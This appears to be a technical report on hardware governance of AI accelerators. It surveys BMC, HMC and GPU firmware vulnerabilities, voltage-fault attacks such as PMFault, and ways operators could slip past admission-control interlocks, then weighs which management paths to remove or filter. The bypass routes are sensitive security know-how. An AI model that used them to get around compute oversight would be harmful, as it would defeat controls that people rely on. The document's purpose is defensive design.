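Erasure makes some faults harder for engineers to diagnose. Caliptra's debug pin must be high before the security block leaves reset, so an accelerator that freezes during normal work has to restart before anyone can unlock it. The restart may destroy evidence of the fault, and Kallimatada and colleagues consider JTAG most valuable when a chip has frozen and nothing else responds. Engineers could restart the chip with debug enabled and try to reproduce the fault, but rare faults are hard to reproduce. For a chip under a governance rule, leaving some faults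 undiagnosed is probably better than exposing its keys.

The chip should not erase its usage records, however, or an operator could request debugging just to clear them. The guarantee processor should send out a signed copy of those records before the port opens, and the chip should restart from verified firmware before it accepts work again.

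## Have these management paths been compromised in practice?

Yes, attackers have broken into BMCs on real servers. There is much less evidence of compromise closer to the accelerator. NVIDIA has fixed flaws that would have let a BMC administrator take over the management controller on a GPU board, but there is no public record of anyone using those flaws in an attack.

Most of the researchers who found these flaws were studying how an outsider could break in. An operator trying to bypass an admission scheme already has the BMC's password, so a flaw helps only if it lets the operator do something the password does not.

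### A BMC flaw that attackers used

The best-documented case concerns MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI supplies to server makers. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085, that gave an attacker full administrative access without a username or password. The flaw was in a Redfish interface designed for the link between the host and the BMC, but attackers could exploit it remotely. According to Eclypsium's own account, *A Historic First*, an attacker could control the server, replace its firmware, make it restart endlessly or damage it with excessive voltage. AMI released a fix, which each server maker then had to build into its own firmware.

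CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, citing evidence of active exploitation. Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the vendor's mitigations or, if there were none, stop using the product, according to *CVE-2024-54085*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Eclypsium notes that it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue.

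CISA's catalogue entry, as the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces it, lists use in ransomware as "Unknown". CISA did not identify the attackers or the victims, so the public cannot tell whether any of the servers contained accelerators. Some could have, since AMI sells an add-on for NVIDIA's boards. Eclypsium expects AI data centres to attract such attacks, but it sells BMC security products and gives no example of an attack on one.

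Attacks on BMCs predate the CISA listing. *Lights Out*, a 2026 conference talk by the security researcher HD Moore, lists iLOBleed, an implant that the security firm Amnpardaz described in 2021. It infected iLO 4, HPE's management controller. In 2019, Eclypsium had shown that malicious BMC firmware on a rented physical server could remain after the server passed to the next customer.

### How many BMCs are exposed

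Operators are supposed to keep BMCs on an isolated network, but many do not. A scan by Lava researchers on 6 May 2026 found 36,872 internet addresses that answered IPMI, the older management protocol. BTW Media reports that 24,650 of them, about two-thirds, returned data derived from a password before the caller logged in. That weakness has been public since 2013. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management systems* (Plumb, 2026) reports more than 36,000 vulnerable controllers, but that figure appears to include every address that answered.

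A separate scan supports the lower figure. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports that about 51,000 devices responded to IPMI and that 23,000 to 25,000 of them gave out password data in this way.

Some of the exposed machines were GPU servers. Lava's researchers recovered the factory-format passwords of two recent Supermicro systems at an unnamed GPU provider. They did not log in, and they say the provider later fixed the exposure. This is evidence that a commercial accelerator operator left its BMCs open to strangers, although it is second-hand and nobody tested what the BMCs could do to the GPUs. Kerner reports that Moore also found devices with about a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware behind a web login with no password.

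Moore's wider research, presented in August 2026, confirmed 123 vulnerabilities in products from eight vendors. Most had no patch at the time. runZero, which Moore co-founded, lists Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI and OpenBMC among the affected implementations. It is withholding each flaw's technical details until the disclosure process for that flaw ends, and advises operators to isolate management interfaces and restrict who can connect to them.

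OpenBMC is the most relevant of these to accelerators, because NVIDIA has contributed code to it for managing GPUs. In September, the runZero post *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software that let attackers bypass authentication and escalate privileges. A GPU server would be exposed only if its maker included that software and left it switched on.

Moore's research found new flaws that raised the share of BMCs known to be trivial to take over. The share rose from about 12% to 30% in Moore's sample of internal networks, and from 8% to 21% on the public internet. The internal figures come from an anonymised private sample, so they may not represent large AI data centres, which often have dedicated security teams. The new flaws were in firmware that was already installed, which suggests that any count of known flaws is a lower bound. Moore did much of the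 work with language models in about a month, and others could do the same.

### Flaws that help someone with a login

Vulnerability databases rate a 2026 flaw in the management controller of Cisco's servers 9.8 out of 10 for severity, one of the highest recent scores for a management controller. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* explains that the flaw could let a remote attacker with no login take over an administrator's account.

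The Hacker News (2025) reports much lower severity scores, 6.6 and 6.4, for two flaws in how Supermicro's BMCs check the signature on new firmware. Either flaw could cause the controller to accept an altered image.

The Supermicro flaws are worse for an admission scheme than the Cisco flaw. The Cisco flaw gives an outsider an administrator account, but the operator already has one. With the Supermicro flaws, an operator could replace the BMC's firmware with its own version that omits any filter or log the scheme had added.

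The Supermicro flaws also show the limits of relying on patches. In January 2025, Supermicro released fixes for three flaws in its firmware validation. Ivanov's *Broken Trust* (2025) reports that the security company Binarly found a way around one of those fixes. The bypass became CVE-2025-7937, and Binarly found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6198, in other Supermicro products. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the MBD-X12STW motherboard as affected by the bypass.

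Supermicro published a security bulletin on the new flaws in September 2025. For the eight months before that, an inspector who confirmed that a server had the January update could have wrongly concluded that its BMC would reject altered firmware. According to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), CISA had recorded no exploitation of the second flaw at the time of its assessment, but rated the possible technical impact as "total".

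A third kind of flaw is in the software that issues commands to BMCs. Ironic, part of the OpenStack cloud software, installs and manages physical servers. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes how a user with permission to deploy a server could also send arbitrary commands to its BMC. Only system administrators could use one way of sending such commands, but the user could also send them through the steps that Ironic ran during deployment. OpenStack fixed this in July 2026, in versions 29.0.6, 32.0.2, 35.0.2 and 37.0.1.

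The Ironic flaw gives the owner of a data centre little extra access. It matters more for a junior employee or customer whom the owner trusts to deploy machines but not to manage them. If a scheme relies on management software to decide who may send a command, its designers have to check every feature that can produce that command.

### From the BMC to the accelerator board

The HMC, which sits between the BMC and the GPUs, could protect the GPUs from a compromised BMC, but only if the BMC's administrator cannot take over the HMC.

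NVIDIA has twice fixed a failure of that separation. NVD's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* describes a flaw in the eight-GPU Hopper baseboard that could let someone with administrative access to the BMC gain administrative access to the HMC. An attacker could then run code, tamper with data or put equipment out of service. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 4 March 2025 and rated the flaw "High". The flaw affected firmware versions 1.3.0 to 1.5.0, according to GCVE (2025).

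The second flaw, CVE-2025-23337, has an almost identical description but affects the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. NVIDIA released an update on 16 September 2025 that blocks unauthorised access from the BMC to the HMC, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025). GCVE (2025) lists GB200 version 1.2, B300 version 0.6 and a GB300 version labelled "0.8 dev drop" as affected. The B300 and GB300 versions look like pre-release firmware, so the flaw may have reached few production machines of those types.

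Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-0114* gives the Hopper flaw a severity score of 8.1, while Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23337* gives the later flaw 6.7. The scores differ because the formula depends partly on whether a flaw lets an attacker cross from one security authority to another. The Hopper score counts the step from BMC to HMC as such a crossing, and the later score does not. Counted the same way, the later flaw would have scored 8.2. An admission scheme that uses the HMC as a safeguard needs that step to be a real boundary, however the flaws are scored.

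Neither flaw is known to give an attacker control of a GPU. The "code execution" in these records most plausibly means running code on the HMC. An administrator can already send ordinary Redfish requests through the BMC to the HMC. Taking over the HMC would also let an attacker skip its checks and send messages directly to the GPUs, including the power, clock and partition commands in nsmd. But the GPU's secure boot and any limits in its firmware would still apply. CISA's assessments list no exploitation of either flaw.

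The greater danger is that, on an unpatched board, the operator could have used the BMC to remove any filter that a defender had put on the HMC. An operator that wanted to do this would have a reason not to install NVIDIA's update, so a verifier would need signed evidence of the HMC's firmware version.

### Flaws in the GPU board's own components

Several recent flaws are closer to the accelerator, but their known effects are milder. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a misconfiguration of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up code, that could let an attacker set an unsafe debug access level. NVD's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* gives the same description for the LS10, the NVLink switch chip on Hopper baseboards.

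The only effect listed for these two flaws is denial of service. Either the unsafe level did not open the chip's memory, or nobody had shown that it did. An outsider cannot tell which without NVIDIA's documentation of its debug levels. CISA had recorded no exploitation of the LS10 flaw as of its September 2025 assessment, according to GCVE (2025).

In March 2026, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-33242, a flaw in a microcontroller on the B300. GCVE (2026) reports that it could let someone change unsupported settings and put the hardware into a bad state, which could cause denial of service or data tampering. CISA had recorded no exploitation of this flaw either. NVD shows that NVIDIA classified it as one where internal or debug modes allow someone to override locks. This matters because a scheme that fixes a clock ceiling or a partition depends on some kind of lock. The public description does not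 establish whether this flaw affected any such lock.

Mondoo's *CVE-2024-0141* describes a flaw in the VBIOS on Hopper baseboards that a tenant could exploit without using a management controller. Someone with a tenant's access to the GPU could put it into a bad state by writing to a setting. The stated effect is again denial of service. In principle, admission control at the host link could have blocked the write if its rules had covered that setting.

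### The power-control bus

A processor gets its power from a voltage regulator, a separate component that takes commands over a small bus. If the voltage is too low for the clock speed, the processor can make errors before it crashes. In 2019, researchers used a software interface to lower the voltage and cause such errors inside Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature meant to protect a program even from the machine's administrator. Intel responded with updates that let server makers disable the interface.

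*VoltPillager*, by Zitai Chen and colleagues at the University of Birmingham, showed in 2021 that an attacker could still change a processor's voltage through the wires beneath the interface. The researchers connected a small, cheap microcontroller to the bus between an Intel processor and its voltage regulator. By sending their own voltage commands, they caused errors inside SGX and recovered encryption keys, even with Intel's protection in place. They had to open the machine to do this, and Intel considered such attacks outside the scope of SGX's protections.

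Two years later, Chen and David Oswald removed the need for physical access in *PMFault*. They studied a Supermicro X11SSL server board, where the BMC and the voltage regulator shared an I2C-based management bus. Weaknesses in the BMC let privileged software on the host reach that bus without logging in to the BMC. As before, lowering the voltage caused errors inside SGX, and raising it beyond the specified range permanently damaged Xeon processors. The researchers reported the flaws to Supermicro and believed its next generation of boards was not vulnerable.

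Intel's update blocked a software interface to the voltage regulator, but the regulator still accepted commands from other devices on the same bus. An accelerator's power cap could be bypassed in the same way. A GPU's firmware may reject a request for too many watts, but that check is irrelevant if a management controller can send commands directly to the voltage regulator.

Both papers concern Intel processors in older machines, and neither tested an accelerator. An accelerator module's regulators might sit behind a controller that doesn't forward voltage commands. Even where the bus is reachable, random calculation errors would do little to help an operator complete a long training run. The ability to destroy chips would be more useful to a saboteur than to such an operator.

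A voltage fault is more useful to an operator if it disrupts a single decision, such as the signature check at start-up. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Robert Buhren and colleagues did this to the security processor in AMD's server chips, but they needed equipment wired to the board.

### How close the cases come to controlling an accelerator

None of these cases shows someone running unapproved code on a data-centre accelerator through a management path. They differ in what they would add to an operator's existing powers:

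| Case | Most control shown or described | What it would add for an operator |
|---|---|---|
| MegaRAC and Cisco login flaws | Administrator of the BMC | Almost nothing |
| Supermicro signature flaws | The BMC's firmware | Removal of filters and logs on the BMC |
| NVIDIA HMC flaws | Administrator of the HMC | Removal of filters and logs on the HMC |
| VBIOS and LS10 debug flaws | Debug level of a GPU or switch | Unknown beyond denial of service |
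| PMFault | Voltage of a server processor | Unproven on accelerators |

The lack of accelerator cases is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because few independent researchers can take apart an eight-GPU server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and runs largely proprietary firmware. NVIDIA does some of this work itself. Moore credits two of its researchers with finding 18 BMC bugs in 2023, and NVIDIA says its team built nine working exploits, partly to check whether its own products were susceptible. A state could do the same work and keep its findings secret.

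There is no public case of a management path defeating a governance mechanism on an accelerator, but operators have not yet deployed interlocks to attack. SGX is a reasonable comparison because Intel designed it to withstand attacks by the machine's own administrator. *PMFault* broke SGX from software on the host, through a management bus that Intel's protections did not cover.

A commercial restriction on a consumer GPU also failed, although not through a management path. In 2021, NVIDIA sold the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limit on how fast it could mine cryptocurrency. Weeks later, the company acknowledged that it had accidentally released a developer driver that removed the limit. The driver came from NVIDIA, so users did not have to break a signature check.

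### An owner needs no exploit

Vulnerability databases do not list what an operator can do with its own BMC's password, because the equipment is working as designed. An operator could therefore use every management path described so far on a fully patched server. Patching is still necessary, because a filter on the BMC or the HMC offers little protection if the operator can replace the firmware beneath it.

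Login flaws can also give an operator an excuse. If an inspector finds a forbidden command in the BMC's log, the operator could blame an intruder, and the claim might be true, because so many BMCs are easy to take over. A scheme could hold the operator responsible for every command its BMCs send, whoever issued it. That would give the operator a strong reason to secure them, but would also let a rival frame an honest operator by breaking into one.

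## Which paths can be disabled, and what would operators lose?

An operator with the BMC password still can't use a management path that has been removed. Owners would lose little if working accelerators had no debug ports or factory test pins. Operators would find it much harder to give up temperature readings, fault reports, resets, power caps and security patches.

### Ways to remove a path

A defender can use five methods to disable a path, listed here from weakest to strongest: a software setting, a board strap, an unconnected pin, a blown fuse, or a secure enclosure around the wires. The methods differ in who can reverse them and on how many machines at once.

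A software setting is weak because someone can reverse it remotely across a whole fleet. Xilinx's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC JTAG Enable in U-Boot* shows how to change one chip family's start-up software so it can turn JTAG back on after secure boot. The change has no effect if the chip's JTAG-disable fuse is blown. A setting can also take effect late. AMD's *JTAG Port Disable (Passive)* (2025) describes an option in an FPGA's configuration file that closes the port only once the file has loaded. Such settings are more useful if the operator cannot sign the software that contains them.

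A strap is a pin that a board's designer ties to ground or leaves floating to select a mode, and a jumper is a removable link that does the same. A technician can reverse either in minutes but has to visit each machine. A fuse can stop such a change from taking effect. On some Jetson computers, NVIDIA provides one that makes the chip ignore the strap that selects its start-up device.

The Open Compute Project gives its accelerator modules a pin that disconnects the baseboard's JTAG wiring. The pin's name includes "debug enable", which suggests that the module may then allow debugging by another route. An inspector who found the wiring disconnected therefore could not conclude that debugging was off.

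If a board leaves a pin unconnected, someone usually has to add a wire to each board to connect it, which takes skill. Open Compute modules are an exception because they fit interchangeable baseboards, so an operator can move a module from a baseboard that leaves the JTAG pins unconnected to one that connects them.

A blown fuse is usually permanent, but its effect depends on the chip. AMD's *TAP Controller Instruction Availability* (2026) describes a fuse that disables every JTAG instruction except the one that identifies the chip. Microchip's *Physical Restrictions for JTAG Debug Mode* describes one that permanently disables debugging of a chip's secure software but leaves other debugging available. On NVIDIA's computers for vehicles, start-up code locks JTAG once someone has blown the production fuse, but NVIDIA's *Enabling JTAG Support on Secure Targets* describes a special start-up configuration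 that can reopen it. An inspector therefore needs to know what a fuse does as well as whether it is blown.

JTAG on the Jetson computers is on by default and stays on until someone blows a fuse. An operator responsible for blowing the fuse could leave it intact, so the vendor should blow it before sale.

Reversing a permanent fuse means attacking the chip itself, as Plin did to a microcontroller with expensive laboratory equipment. Advanced AI chips would be harder to edit because, as Petrie notes, their features are smaller than most common ion-beam editing tools can resolve. An attacker would also have to make thousands of edits per chip to defeat Petrie's off-switch design, whereas a debug fuse may be a single target.

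A secure enclosure can protect wires even when the chip has no suitable fuse, because an attacker has to get past the enclosure's sensors to reach them. Petrie and Aarne found four tamper-responsive devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

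An enclosure keeps people away from the wires, but any controller inside it can still send commands over them.

### What "not connected" means on a BlueField-2

NVIDIA's pin table for the BlueField-2 network card lists all five JTAG pins on the card's edge connector, which plugs into the PCIe slot, as "Not Connected". This proves only that a BMC cannot debug the card through the slot's JTAG wires.

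The table does not show where the chip's own JTAG pins go. They might end at test pads on the card, a separate connector or another chip. The edge connector also has a working SMBus connection, and the card has a USB connector and an NC-SI connector. NC-SI is the standard for sharing a network port with a BMC. On many models, the NC-SI connector also carries I2C and a serial console for the card's Arm processor or the card's own BMC. Some versions include a reset line for the Arm processor.

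To show that the card has no usable debug port, an inspector would need its full circuit diagram and the state of the chip's fuses. The inspector would also have to check whether the chip accepts debug commands over USB or I2C.

"Unconnected" can also mean that the card's maker tells the server's designer not to connect a pin. On an older card, the BlueField BF1600, NVIDIA labels the JTAG reset pin "For testing purposes only" and tells the designer to leave it floating. The designer could connect that pin without altering the card.

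### Where to draw the enclosure

The size of the enclosure determines which management wires cross its wall and whether the BMC is inside.

| Boundary | BMC | Management wires that cross |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Outside | The chip's own JTAG, I2C and reset pins, and its links to external flash and voltage regulators |
| Module | Outside | SMBus or I3C, JTAG, serial console, mode pins and power pins |
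| Tray | Usually inside | The BMC's network cable, and any external serial or USB ports |
| Rack | Inside | The management network, and controls for any power or cooling equipment outside |

A chip-level enclosure is hard to open without advanced tools, but it leaves the voltage regulators exposed. A module-level enclosure can cover both the regulators and the flash chip. The satellite controller would be inside this enclosure on a PCIe card such as AMD's Alveo, but outside it on a typical eight-module baseboard.

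At the tray level, the BMC may be on a removable module. The Open Compute Project standardises one called the Data Center Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), which puts management and security hardware behind a single connector. The connector carries other signals besides PCIe. For Project Argus, a design for such a module, the Open Compute Project (2023) lists JTAG, I2C, I3C, USB, NC-SI and serial signals. A commercial version from Flex has a JTAG link to the server's main board and an external network port. If the module stayed outside the enclosure so that technicians could replace it, a JTAG connection might pass through the enclosure wall.

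A rack-level enclosure could receive every management request over one cable, because the Open Compute Project's OpenRMC design provides a rack manager with a Redfish interface. Anyone who took over that manager might be able to reach all 72 GPUs in an NVL72.

Placing the BMC inside the enclosure means trusting its firmware or replacing it, because its owner can still log in over the network. If the BMC is outside, the guarantee processor can treat it as hostile and check each message at the enclosure wall. Given how many flaws researchers have found in BMCs, keeping it outside seems safer, as long as JTAG does not cross the wall with the management bus.

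### What operators would lose

*OCP GPU & Accelerator RAS Requirements*, by Bhimanadhuni, Maddukuri and colleagues at Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA, lists what large cloud operators need to keep accelerators running. The requirements include error reports that identify the part to replace, crash dumps, the cause of every reset, and resets that affect as few components as possible. Without this information, operators may replace the wrong part and see the same fault again.

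Cloud operators especially need these reports out-of-band. When a GPU suffers a catastrophic error, the report may go only to the customer's virtual machine, where the operator cannot see it. A separate report through the BMC would let the operator fix the fault without the customer's help. Out-of-band monitoring can still miss some faults. Some memory errors disable the small processors that would report them, and silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error, takes regular tests to detect.

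A developer that runs its own jobs in its own data centre would lose less, because it can read the driver's reports. The Open Compute Project also requires module makers to supply an in-band tool for firmware updates and recommends one for power caps. The developer could use these tools over the host link, where the guarantee processor can inspect the traffic. In-band tools do not help when the operating system has hung or the accelerator's firmware cannot start.

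Firmware updates fix reliability problems as well as security flaws. At Meta, a bug in storage-drive firmware forced some drives into read-only mode and contributed to interruptions in a large training job. Updates can also cause failures. Bhimanadhuni and colleagues note that after an update, operators often find that a server can no longer detect its GPUs. An operator without a recovery path would have to send those GPUs for repair.

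### How often hardware fails

The Llama 3 training run that Petrie and Aarne cite had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, or about 8.6 a day.

Newer figures suggest fewer interruptions per GPU but more in total. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs in each server, that would be about nine interruptions a day, roughly half the Llama 3 rate per GPU. Hardware caused 78% of them, the same share as among Llama 3's unexpected interruptions. High-bandwidth memory was the largest single cause, at 22.9%, followed by PCIe devices at 18.0%.

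For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. Scaling up the failure count from Meta's 32,000-GPU job in proportion would give about 29 a day. Even the lowest estimate would require many technicians if every failure needed a visit.

Many training failures do not require a hardware reset. *Leto* (2026) separates failures that need only a restart of the training software from those that require a hardware reset, repair or replacement. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, it resolved 73%. Without remote resets, a technician would have to go to the machine for some of the remaining failures.

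Training software that tolerates failures can make repairs less urgent. Salpekar and colleagues divide a job into groups of thousands of GPUs, so that a failure stops one group while the others continue. On about 98,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. They also keep spare GPUs ready, which can save a wait of up to five minutes for replacements. An operator with this software could leave a faulty sealed unit switched off until someone was ready to exchange it.

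### When a sealed unit needs repair

Large enclosures make repairs more expensive. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites monthly hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% at IBM, with many failures requiring vendor repair. If these rates apply independently to each of the 18 four-GPU compute trays in an NVL72 rack, the chance that at least one tray fails in a month is 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30%, at the lower rate and about 60% at the higher.

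If nobody opened the rack for a year, it would lose about four to eight trays. To finish the year with an average of 18 working trays, it would have to start with 23 to 33. Remote resets can fix some failures, so the rack would need fewer than that.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest including spare accelerators in a sealed unit. This would be easier in an NVL72, whose GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grid of chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between others. They roughly guess that operators would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% under regulation and 20% with high-level support. Starting with 23 trays instead of 18 means buying 28% more trays.

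Operators would lose much less capacity if each tray were sealed separately. If each faulty tray spent a month at an authorised repair centre, about 2% to 5% of trays would be away at any time. Before a tray left, the guarantee processor would export its usage records and erase its keys, as it would before debugging. The repair centre would open and fix the tray, seal it again and register it with new keys.

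Operators can often identify the faulty unit without a debug port. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in training jobs, and their monitoring tool correctly identified the server in 97.8% of cases. They traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, although some investigations took days. To find silent corruption, they repeat the same training steps on many servers and compare the results.

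Disabling a debug port makes it harder to find out why a chip failed. Digi, which makes small embedded computers, advises against completely disabling JTAG because it uses the port in manufacturing and may need it for returned products. It recommends a mode that blocks debugging but still allows tests of the board's connections. AMD's *Disabling Control Registers Setup* describes a fuse that prevents even AMD from using a chip's internal test registers. A vendor that needs to diagnose returned chips can instead use a signed unlock, such as the one in AMD's *Authenticated JTAG* (2026).

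Operators could also use repairs to hide cheating. If 2% to 5% of trays fail each month, a fleet of 10,000 could send out 200 to 500 for repair every month, and an operator could try to hide a few modified trays among them. Petrie and Aarne recommend access rules that stop operators from disguising tampering as maintenance. Someone other than the operator should open and reseal the trays.

### Functions that must survive for safety

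Thermal shutdown, leak response and emergency power reduction have to work even if the BMC or the guarantee processor has failed, but none of them requires general access to the accelerator.

When an Open Compute module dangerously overheats, its own circuits turn off its power and signal the baseboard, which cuts the module's power supply. The signal stays on until the baseboard restarts that supply. The signal wire carries only this warning out of the module, so it could cross an enclosure wall without letting commands in.

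Leak response can work in a similar way: a sensor inside the enclosure detects the leak, and equipment outside cuts the power and stops the coolant. The Open Compute Project recommends an annual failure rate below 0.3% for cold plates, the liquid-cooled plates that draw heat from chips. At that limit, a data centre with 100,000 plates would have 300 failures a year, though not all would be leaks. Besides the automatic shutdown, operators would need to know where each leak is.

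Emergency power reduction requires a signal into the accelerator. Waiting for a signature could be dangerous, so an admission control scheme should let the signal through immediately but allow it only to slow or stop the chip. The scheme should also record each use, because a slower clock can make an energy-based meter undercount.

Operators need ordinary power caps to manage electricity use and individual GPU resets to recover hung machines, but these commands are less urgent and can usually wait for an authorisation check.

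### Which paths to keep

Wiring alone can make some paths read-only. A serial console has separate wires for sending and receiving, so cutting the receive wire lets it print logs but not accept commands. SMBus uses the same data wire in both directions, and a BMC has to send a request to read a temperature. A read-only SMBus connection therefore needs a filter that allows only approved read requests.

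Operators can give up error injection more easily than error reporting. The requirements from Bhimanadhuni and colleagues call for error reporting on production machines, but the first version of those requirements lets suppliers provide error injection through separate test firmware.

The sorting below applies to a working accelerator in a data centre. An authorised repair centre could have wider access once the accelerator has erased its keys.

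| Path or function | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| JTAG | Remove | It may expose all memory, and operators can usually find faulty units without it |
| Manufacturing, test and recovery pins | Remove | A repair centre can use them after opening the unit |
| Vendor links between modules | Remove | They are optional and can bypass both the host and the BMC |
| Error injection | Remove | Test machines can run separate firmware |
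| Link between the host and the BMC | Remove | It lets host software go around the interlock |
| USB management connection | Remove if SMBus can replace it | It can carry model weights much faster |
| Out-of-band clock and partition commands | Remove | Operators can make these changes in-band |
| Serial console | Keep read-only | Its logs help to diagnose start-up faults |
| Temperature readings and error reports | Keep read-only | Cooling and repairs depend on them |
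| Overheating and leak warnings | Keep read-only | They only need to send a signal out |
| Emergency power reduction | Keep under control | It must act at once, but only to slow or stop the chip |
| Power caps and resets | Keep under control | They protect the electricity supply and recover hung machines |
| Out-of-band firmware updates | Keep under control | Some security fixes and recoveries need them |
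| Management messages over PCIe | Keep under control | The H100 uses them during start-up |
| Module's bus for reading baseboard identity | Keep under control | Open Compute modules need it in multi-server systems |
| BMC network port | Keep under control | It carries the remaining readings and commands |
| Management of NVLink switches | Keep under control | It determines which GPUs can work together |

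## How can the paths that stay open be filtered and authorised?

An admission scheme has to leave operators some management paths and control the commands sent over them. It can check each command on the wire or at the accelerator, or make the guarantee processor the accelerator's only manager.

### Filters on the wire

An SMBus filter is a relay that splits the bus in two, with one set of wires running to the BMC and another to the devices. It repeats a command from the BMC on the device side only if the command is on an allowlist. If nothing else connects the two sides, only the listed commands can reach the devices from the BMC, even if its firmware is hostile.

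Several companies already make such filters. Lattice, a maker of reconfigurable chips, includes one with its design software at no extra cost. *docs/system/arm/aspeed* (Lin, 2025) lists an SMBus filter among the components of the AST1060, a security chip from ASPEED. Intel (2021) published the code for Platform Firmware Resilience, an option for Xeon servers that runs on an FPGA. The code verifies the server's firmware before any of it runs, filters malicious traffic on the system buses, and restores corrupted firmware from a recovery copy.

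Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a similar chip in its Nitro System, which AWS (2024) describes as the platform under every type of rental server it has launched since the beginning of 2018. According to *The components of the Nitro System*, a security chip on the main board intercepts all operations on low-speed management buses, including I2C, and on the memory that stores firmware. The chip also sits on the PCIe connection between the BMC and the main processor, where it can act as a firewall.

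AWS needs this chip partly because it rents out whole machines. The customer controls the main processor completely, and no AWS software runs underneath to stop them from rewriting the firmware. An admission scheme faces much the same problem, but AWS owns the servers it protects, whereas the owner of an AI data centre would have to accept a chip that somebody else controls.

### What an allowlist entry must contain

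Lattice's filter lets every read through and checks only writes. This works for a simple sensor, where reading a register rarely changes anything, but it fails for MCTP. An MCTP packet travels as an SMBus write even when it only carries a request for a temperature reading, and the device replies with another write in the opposite direction. A filter for accelerators therefore has to decode the message inside the packet and let devices start their own transfers. Lattice designed its relay for a single controller, so it would probably need changes.

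A filter in OpenBMC for the older IPMI protocol has more detailed rules. Mohanan's *Adding KCS-SMM channel restriction to whitelist* edits entries that each contain a function group, a command and a mask of the channels that may use the command. One mask allows a command from every channel except number 7. According to OpenBMC's change history, the filter also depends on a restriction mode and on whether the host has finished its start-up tests. The filter runs as software on the BMC, so it cannot restrain a compromised BMC, but its format is a useful starting point.

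IPMI entries of this kind have no range of permitted values. AWS checks values elsewhere in its system: according to AWS's *Passive communications design*, both ends of a Nitro connection validate the parameters of each command. An entry for an accelerator's power cap would need all of these elements:

| Field | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bus and sender | Management bus, from the BMC | Another controller could use the BMC's permission |
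| Address | Accelerator 3 | A rule meant for one device could apply to another |
| Command | PLDM Type 2, set effector 50 | The same PLDM command could change a different setting |
| Value range | 200 to 700 watts | The BMC could choose any value that the firmware allows |
| Device state | Running approved firmware, usage total loaded | The command could take effect during start-up or recovery |

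The filter should block everything that is not on the list, including undocumented vendor-specific messages. It also has to interpret values correctly. A device that counts in tenths of a watt would treat the number 7,000 as 700 watts, and a firmware update could change the effector's number or its scale. After every update, the filter should read the device's description of its effectors and stop forwarding changes if the description no longer matches the rules.

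MCTP can split a long message across several packets, so the filter may have to hold the early packets until it has the whole command. The delay is negligible for a short command.

Filters can also disrupt normal traffic. Intel's *CPLD Release notes* record that, on one Xeon server board, the speed of the filter's internal clock was changed so that the bus could run at 100 kHz and long messages from one model of power supply could get through. Intel (2024) also fixed a fault in which the BMC logged an SMBus link error. The Open Compute Project prefers a bus speed of 1 MHz for accelerator modules, ten times the speed on that server board, so a filter that works on an ordinary server may be too slow for an accelerator board.

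A configuration mistake can be worse than a delay. Liu's *fix(ast10x0-spim): correct control bits and mux polarity* repaired an open-source driver for the AST1060's filter on the flash memory bus. The driver had set the wrong control bits, reversed the switch between the security chip and the host, and used a guessed format for the filter's rules. Engineers can catch such errors only by sending forbidden commands to the finished board and confirming that none gets through.

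### Why encryption blinds a filter

In an SPDM protected session, the BMC and a device agree on secret keys and encrypt the messages between them. A filter on the wire can still read the addresses and see that a message is encrypted, but it cannot read the command. It therefore cannot tell a temperature request from a request for 1,000 watts, except perhaps by message length.

A filter can't read encrypted messages, so its list of permitted commands is useless if it lets them through. If the defender blocks them instead, anyone who reaches the wires could read or forge commands. SPDM also allows sessions that authenticate messages without encrypting them, and a filter could read those. However, *SPDM Authorization* (Krishnamurthy and Phuong, 2025) describes an authorisation procedure that runs inside an encrypted session.

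The remaining option is to give the filter its own keys. It would set up one session with the BMC and another with the accelerator, then decrypt, check and re-encrypt every command. In its session with the accelerator, the filter would act as the manager. Redfish traffic on a large baseboard needs the same treatment because it normally runs over an encrypted web connection.

### Proving the device and proving the manager

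A filter protects a device that accepts commands from anyone. The device itself can also be made to check who sent a command, but the identity checks that accelerators commonly support verify the device's identity rather than the sender's.

Blocker and colleagues require the management controller to authenticate the accelerator. The controller requests the accelerator's certificate and sends a random challenge, which the accelerator signs with its private key. The controller then verifies the signature. This protects the operator from counterfeit hardware, but a genuine accelerator would give the same answers to a hijacked controller.

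The required SPDM commands in that document cover certificates, challenges and firmware measurements, but none of them sets up a protected session. A card could therefore meet the requirements and still be unable to use any authorisation that depends on a session.

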